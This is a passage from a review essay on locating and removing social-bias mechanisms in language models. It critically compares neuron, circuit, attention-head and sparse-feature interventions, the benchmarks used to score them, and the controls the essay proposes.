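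The twenty-run experiment can also be read as evidence that the circuits are partly stable. Without the penalty, circuits of about 990 edges had 20 edges in common across all twenty runs. The number expected by chance is effectively zero, though Chen and colleagues present the overlap as negligible. With the penalty, 11 edges still appeared in every run, and a circuit of those 11 alone was enough to get over 90% of the sentences right.

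Chen and colleagues reply that even this core is dispensable. They banned three of its edges, which reached 86.7% by themselves, from the search. The search still found good circuits when it handled sentences that name John first separately from sentences that name Mary first, but it found none with an accuracy above 80% for both orders together. This result supports the localists' view more than it weakens it, because it suggests that a circuit has fewer substitutes when it must work on more varied prompts.

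Research on bias also provides direct evidence that the located parts recur. Gamboa and colleagues found neurons that overlapped between languages far more than expected by chance, and Liu and colleagues found politics neurons that recurred across templates. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that three open models hold gender information mainly in feed-forward layers, where patching can reliably change it. In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran trace bias to specific layers in four models.

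Agreement is much easier to reach about layers than about neurons or edges, but the results for layers still conflict. Ma and colleagues report that Adiga and colleagues found bias concentrated in later layers, but most of the layers Chandna and colleagues name for Llama-2 are early. The finding about gender in healthcare may concern group recognition rather than a stereotype.

### A replication that could settle it

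A decisive study would start with an association that the model expresses under every wording, such as "she" after "nurse" in twenty different sentence frames. Otherwise a change in the parts could simply follow a change in behaviour, as it may have with the nationalities. The researchers would run the search several times on each frame with different samples of professions, confirm the candidates by exact patching, and compute

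stability = (overlap between frames − chance) ÷ (overlap within a frame − chance)

If two searches on the same frame overlap by 42%, searches on different frames by 22%, and random sets by 2%, stability is (22 − 2) ÷ (42 − 2), or 0.5. A value near 1 would mean that wording makes no difference beyond the noise of the search. If the overlap within a frame is itself close to chance, the method is too unreliable to support any conclusion about the model.

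Measuring how much the located parts overlap across prompts isn't enough, because different parts can have the same function. Researchers should also switch off the parts located with one prompt template and measure the effect on the model's responses to the other templates. They should switch off the same number of parts each time and compare the effect with that of switching off random parts from the same layers. Parts that matter equally for grammar, or for words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress", shouldn't count as encoding the stereotype.

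Comparing models needs a different test because neuron 221 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 221 in another. Researchers could train several copies of a small model from different random weights and check whether the same kind of part has the same function in each. For example, they could test whether early feed-forward blocks derive a gender from the profession in every copy. Yahia and colleagues found differences between Qwen and Llama, which suggests that the answer may depend on the model family.

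## Does changing the located parts remove the stereotype and nothing else?

Researchers usually test a proposed location by changing it. If a few neurons hold GPT-2's link between nurses and women, switching them off should weaken that link and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Even when this appears to work, the neurons may not store the association, because changing many other parts of the model might have the same effect on its output. Switching them off may also cause damage that nobody measured.

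### Edits that work almost everywhere

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of evidence on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. They located each fact with activation patching, adding noise to the subject and then restoring feed-forward outputs a few layers at a time. They then edited the model with ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as a wrong country for Paris.

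Edits did not work better in the layers where the first method located a fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between location and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the location of each fact raised this to only 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. By its own measure, it succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. But this also supports the main objection, because if an edit works almost everywhere, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact was stored there.

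Defenders of localisation can reply that restoring a fact and overwriting it are different tasks. When Hase and colleagues tried a form of editing closer to the location test, editing success was related to the location results, although the choice of layer still predicted it much better. They accept that the location method gives insight into how models store facts. Switching a part off is also better evidence than ROME's edits, because ROME writes new content into the model, while an ablation can only have an effect if the model was using the part or if removing it disrupts later layers.

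Dai and colleagues relied on ablation to argue that a few neurons store a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, question whether "knowledge" is the right word. They note that earlier work by Geva and colleagues found neurons responding to shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a", and they call the later claim about stored knowledge ambitious. Dai and colleagues had tried to exclude such neurons by using several prompts for each fact. The same problem arises with stereotypes, because a neuron that detects a template's wording could affect the pronoun after "nurse" even if it has nothing to do with nurses.

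### Five tasks for recognition and stereotyping

Shan and Mueller designed their experiment to detect one important side effect, that the model becomes worse at recognizing groups. In five separate tasks, Gemma-2-9B labels 400 first names by race and by gender, labels 41 professions by race and by gender, and matches the professions with levels of education. If a set of sparse features carries only the stereotype, removing those features should make the labels for professions more even while the names keep their correct labels.

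Shan and Mueller measure bias in the profession tasks as

KL = Σ P log(P ÷ R)

where P is the share of the model's answers that use a label and R is that label's share in the reference. An even split between two genders scores 0. A model that calls a profession male 90% of the time scores 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

For each task, they ranked features by attribution and by correlation, then zeroed the top 100 in each layer. The table shows what happened to names and professions for the same kind of group.

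| Features zeroed | Names labelled correctly (%) | Profession bias |
|---|---|---|
| Race: none | 94.9 | 0.910 |
| Race of names, by attribution | 92.9 | 0.599 |
| Race of names, by correlation | 95.2 | 1.125 |
| Race of professions, by attribution | 94.3 | 0.700 |
| Race of professions, by correlation | 81.1 | 1.011 |
| Gender: none | 87.3 | 0.686 |
| Gender of names, by attribution | 88.0 | 0.644 |
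| Gender of names, by correlation | 87.5 | 0.656 |
| Gender of professions, by attribution | 87.3 | 0.662 |
| Gender of professions, by correlation | 87.6 | 0.690 |

Attribution gave the best results for both race and gender. It cut racial bias by up to 34% while lowering accuracy on names by two points, which is good evidence that a model can lose some of a stereotype and still recognise the group. Choosing features by correlation increased racial bias. Zeroing only the features on both lists for the race of names almost doubled racial bias, to 1.784.

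The gender result is weaker than it looks because nearly all of the reduction comes from three professions. Bias fell by an average of 0.042 across 41 professions, or about 1.72 in total. Bias for cook, CEO and supervisor fell by a combined 1.67, and most of the other professions didn't change at all. For race, bias fell sharply for sheriffs and engineers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

Correlation worked better for education, reducing the distance from US labour statistics by 31%. Attribution increased that distance by 75% because the model fell back on "Bachelor" for almost everyone, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. Before the change, the model gave teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25%. Afterwards, it always gave them a bachelor's. Counsellors went from 25% bachelor's and 75% master's to 86% bachelor's and 14% high school.

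Even the successful education result includes some doubtful changes. The model always gave lawyers a doctoral degree before the correlation features were removed, but did so only 43% of the time afterward, with the rest split between bachelor's and master's degrees. American lawyers normally need a professional doctorate, so in this case the removal seems to have erased knowledge rather than bias.

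It is also unclear what the attribution features do. The highest-scoring ones responded to dates, programming syntax and technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. A simpler possibility is that these features help the model produce a structured list, and that disturbing them makes its less certain answers more random. Its answers about names would then be affected less, because names have a right answer that the model predicts reliably. The evidence from side effects on formatting is mixed. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another model, rose by 70.5% when the researchers zeroed the attribution features for gender and professions, but by only 3.4% in the best result for race.

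In a further test, the model had to write the label before the word. Every ablation of race features then lowered accuracy on names and increased bias, so the earlier success depended on the prompt format. But in another test, on 240 Winogender sentences in which the pronoun goes against the occupation's usual gender, zeroing the attribution features raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. The other three ways of choosing features raised it to at least 78.3%, which is only about three fewer correct sentences than 79.6%. If the choice of features matters this little, zeroing random features might work nearly as well, but none of the four sets was random.

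### Zero is a different dose for every prompt

Setting a neuron to zero sounds like a neutral act, but its effect depends on the neuron's usual values. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every intervention on one scale by comparing two matched prompts:

dose = (new activation − midpoint) ÷ (normal activation − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint on both prompts, and −1 sets it to its value on the other prompt.

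Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 after "nurse" and 2 after "carpenter", and higher values favour "she". The midpoint is 4. Zeroing the neuron in the nurse sentence gives a dose of (0 − 4) ÷ (6 − 4) = −2, which pushes it well past its value for "carpenter". In the carpenter sentence, the dose is (0 − 4) ÷ (2 − 4) = 2, which doubles the existing push towards "he". Zeroing this neuron would therefore weaken one stereotype and strengthen another. Setting it to 4 in both sentences would remove the difference between the two professions.

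The dose scale also helps to explain compensation, in which other components seem to make up for a missing part. Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of four models that carried over half of the model's preference for the right answer when it judged statements true or false. They varied the dose of those neurons and measured the contribution of later components, which mostly followed a straight line:

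contribution = own part + slope × dose

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the main neurons even in the unmodified model, and weakening those neurons reduces this opposition. The apparent repair can therefore occur without any special response to damage.

For example, suppose one neuron adds 4 × dose to the logit lead of "she" over "he", and a later one adds 1 − 1.5 × dose. In the unchanged model, where the dose is 1, the lead is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Ablating the first neuron sets the dose to 0, and the lead becomes 0 + 1 = 1. The lead falls by only 2.5, although the first neuron contributed 4, so the ablation understates that neuron's importance. Setting only the later neuron's output to 0 would raise the lead to 4, making the stereotype stronger.

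Ahmad and colleagues worked with true and false statements, not stereotypes, and chose components whose outputs favoured or opposed words about truth, so the share of brakes may be quite different in other settings. The straight line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and zeroing can easily take the dose outside that range, as it does in the nurse example.

### Equal strength has several meanings

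A comparison between two interventions can mislead if one makes a bigger change than the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that the result can depend on how a researcher makes the changes equal. They calculated how active the same sparse features were in two ways, then patched those features from one sentence into another to, for example, turn "is" into "are". The first method used the autoencoder's own values and was the reference.

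On 304 inputs to a Llama model, the reference patch changed the preferred answer 175 times. When the researchers scaled the second patch to the same length, it missed 11 of those changes and added one. When they instead scaled it to have the same overall effect on next-word probabilities, its results matched those of the reference patch on every input.

Matching the overall effect has a built-in advantage, because the probabilities being matched include those of the two answers, but it didn't always come closest to the reference. On 24 sentences that called for "himself" or "herself", matching the length separately at each word position left an average gap of 0.012 logits from the reference, compared with 0.047 for matching the overall effect. These are small differences on a grammar task, and agreement with the reference doesn't make a patch correct. But many claims that one debiasing method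 beats another also rest on small differences, and researchers often match only the number of parts they switch off.

### Forty neurons and no direction

Three methods from 2026 show how these problems affect attempts to reduce bias. The simplest comes from *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026), which gave small models pairs of prompts such as "The Christian was applying for the job. The interviewer thought" and the same text with "Muslim". A neuron's score is the size of the difference between its average activations on the two prompts, averaged over all the pairs. *Fairness Pruning* permanently zeroed the weights of the highest-scoring neurons and measured bias on BBQ.

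| Model | Religion neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions (%) | Bias, questions with a clear answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on the ambiguous questions, but zeroing 40 increased it. Martra and colleagues attribute this to their score, which has no sign and so doesn't distinguish neurons that promote a stereotype from those that restrain it. They contrast it with the score in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, which measured each neuron's contribution to a stereotyped answer. That study found one to three neurons per stereotype in BERT models, and zeroing them consistently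 made the stereotyped answer less probable.

The method may have another problem besides a missing sign. It will give a high score to any neuron that helps a model tell "Christian" from "Muslim", whether or not that neuron has anything to do with prejudice, so the method measures group recognition.

The changes are also small in absolute terms. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, and the score on those is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by 600. The fall from 5.33% to 3.67% means the difference shrank from 32 answers to 22. The largest change, in the 3-billion-parameter model, was from 36 to 9. Martra and colleagues take that drop as their most direct evidence that the neurons matter, but they didn't zero random neurons to see how many answers would change anyway.

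Martra and colleagues' free-text examples are more revealing than their scores. Asked to continue a sentence about a Black man walking at night as a police officer approached, Llama-3.2-1B wrote "I'm going to shoot you". With five neurons zeroed, it wrote "I'm going to have to search you". But zeroing the same five neurons also changed how it continued a sentence about a Latino family's new neighbours, from a harmless remark about where the family was from to one in which the neighbours "started to hate them". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the range of effects, so the examples don't show how common each effect is.

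General ability hardly changed. The smaller model kept an average of 99.49% of its scores on five tests. Martra and colleagues cite this figure for interventions on up to 40 neurons, but they measured it after zeroing 5 or 20. They conclude that bias and general ability depend on separate circuits, but the evidence is too weak to show this, because zeroing any 20 of the model's 131,072 feed-forward neurons would probably do little harm.

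### Removing four directions from a head

Switching off a whole attention head can remove useful functions along with the biased one. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) presents ROBIN, a method that removes only part of a head's output. ROBIN ranks heads by how sensitive the model's loss is to their attention weights on WinoBias sentences. For each selected head, it compares the outputs on sentences with "he" and with "she", finds the four directions that account for most of the difference, and removes them by projection, as INLP does with a probe's direction.

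Jahan measured bias as the average gap between the model's confidence in the two versions of a sentence, from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for 20 heads. Lower language-modelling scores are better, and the middle figure comes from zeroing whole heads chosen by a simpler ranking.

| Model | WinoBias gap, before and after | Language modelling: unchanged / heads zeroed / ROBIN | StereoSet score, before and after |
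|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 → 2.51 | 13.56 / 25.16 / 14.48 | 56.32 → 57.03 |
| BERT | 45.97 → 19.14 | 12.11 / 13.43 / 11.98 | 54.75 → 55.75 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 → 6.95 | 126.23 / 311.88 / 135.29 | 61.87 → 62.63 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 → 9.78 | 71.35 / 96.31 / 75.59 | 60.16 → 61.68 |

Removing directions gave better language modelling results than zeroing heads. The rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads in every model, so most of the difference must come from what Jahan did to the heads.

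The evidence about bias is much less convincing. Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the improvement, and acknowledges that this could make the method look better than it is. On StereoSet, which Jahan did not use for selection, the overall score moved slightly further from 50 in all four models.

The gap can also shrink for reasons other than a weaker stereotype. Like the gap in IG², it shrinks when a model assigns lower probabilities to both pronouns, even if their ratio stays the same. And because ROBIN removes the directions that separate "he" from "she", it may weaken the model's handling of gender in general.

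### Strengthening neurons instead

KnowBias, the method in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, finds the neurons to strengthen by asking a model 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills. It multiplies the activations of the neurons behind the expected answers by 2 in two Llama models and by 3.5 in Qwen3-4B.

In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised StereoSet's combined score for gender from 70.0 to 85.9 on items that pair whole sentences. Across all the bias tests, KnowBias had a better average rank than seven other methods in each of the three models. But some results got worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the CrowS-Pairs score for religion moved from 57.3 to 62.1, where 50 is ideal. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by less than four points in every model, but all four scores fell in Qwen and in the larger Llama.

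The researchers also strengthened the same number of random neurons, which worked much less well. This control, which the other interventions lack, shows that the choice of neurons mattered, but not that the selected neurons encode knowledge about bias. The expected answer to two of the three kinds of question is "yes", so some of those neurons could favour agreement or short answers instead. Neurons selected with unrelated yes-or-no questions would be a better comparison.

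### When a worse answer counts as progress

One of the KnowBias examples, a StereoSet item about an Eritrean man, raises a larger problem. The unchanged model gave a probability of 0.84 to the continuation in which he was taking food to a homeless shelter and 0.11 to the one in which he was looking for a car to steal. Strengthening the neurons made both about 0.50. The paper presents this as successful debiasing, although the model became over four times as likely to describe the man as a thief.

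StereoSet's ideal score is an even split between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers over the whole dataset, so a model that prefers the kinder answer on one item can improve its total by becoming less kind. An even split on every item would also be a strange goal for a chatbot, because it should rarely give a stereotyped answer such as that a stranger is planning a theft.

The options often differ in more than the stereotype. In another item, about a meeting of African people, the model chooses between "They are very wealthy" and "Most of the people at the meeting are black". The second is an ordinary expectation about who would be there, so preferring it is weak evidence of prejudice. A third item, about a Saudi man, contrasts "pale and very poor" with "dark skin and wore a turban", which mixes skin colour, clothing and wealth. If a model's preference changes after an ablation, we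 can't tell which of the three caused the change.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines such problems, and Jahan cites it for its doubts about whether StereoSet and similar benchmarks measure what they are meant to. CrowS-Pairs avoids the mixture of traits because its pairs differ only in the group word, but it also treats a sentence's probability as a sign of prejudice. "Women are always too sensitive about things" may be probable partly because people quote it to disagree with it.

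Jahan uses the doubts about StereoSet to explain why ROBIN's scores on it didn't improve. That may be right, but the same doubts apply when scores do improve. They also apply to the searches. For example, Gamboa and colleagues chose their neurons with CrowS-Pairs sentences, so defects in those sentences could have influenced which neurons they found.

### A minimum set of controls

The first control is to change random parts. They should come from the same layers as the located ones, have similar normal activity and receive a change of the same size. Researchers should repeat this with many random sets to see how often chance alone shifts 10 or 27 answers on BBQ. Hase and colleagues' findings call for a further comparison, in which researchers put the same effort into changing parts that their search rejected. If that works just as well, the method hasn't located the stereotype, though it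 may still be useful for reducing bias.

Group recognition needs a separate test, run on the model with the same intervention that weakened the stereotype. After an intervention on "nurse", GPT-2 should still write "she" after "actress". Shan and Mueller showed that names are another good test.

Tests of general ability should also apply the intervention at full strength, and should use tasks where the model normally does well, since a model that already scores close to chance has little ability to lose. The tests should include facts related to the stereotype, such as what nurses do or what education a lawyer needs, because an average over unrelated questions can hide the loss of such facts.

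The prompts used for the final measurement should not be used to find the parts, choose how many to change or set the strength of the change. They should also differ from the original template in more than wording. Shan and Mueller's results for race reversed when the label moved to the other side of the word, so a stricter test would also change the format and the task.

Finally, researchers should read what the model writes. They could collect many continuations for each prompt, before and after the change, and have people rate them without knowing which came from the changed model. Reporting how many became less prejudiced, more prejudiced or nonsensical would reveal cases like the Latino family's neighbours, which can cancel out in an average score.
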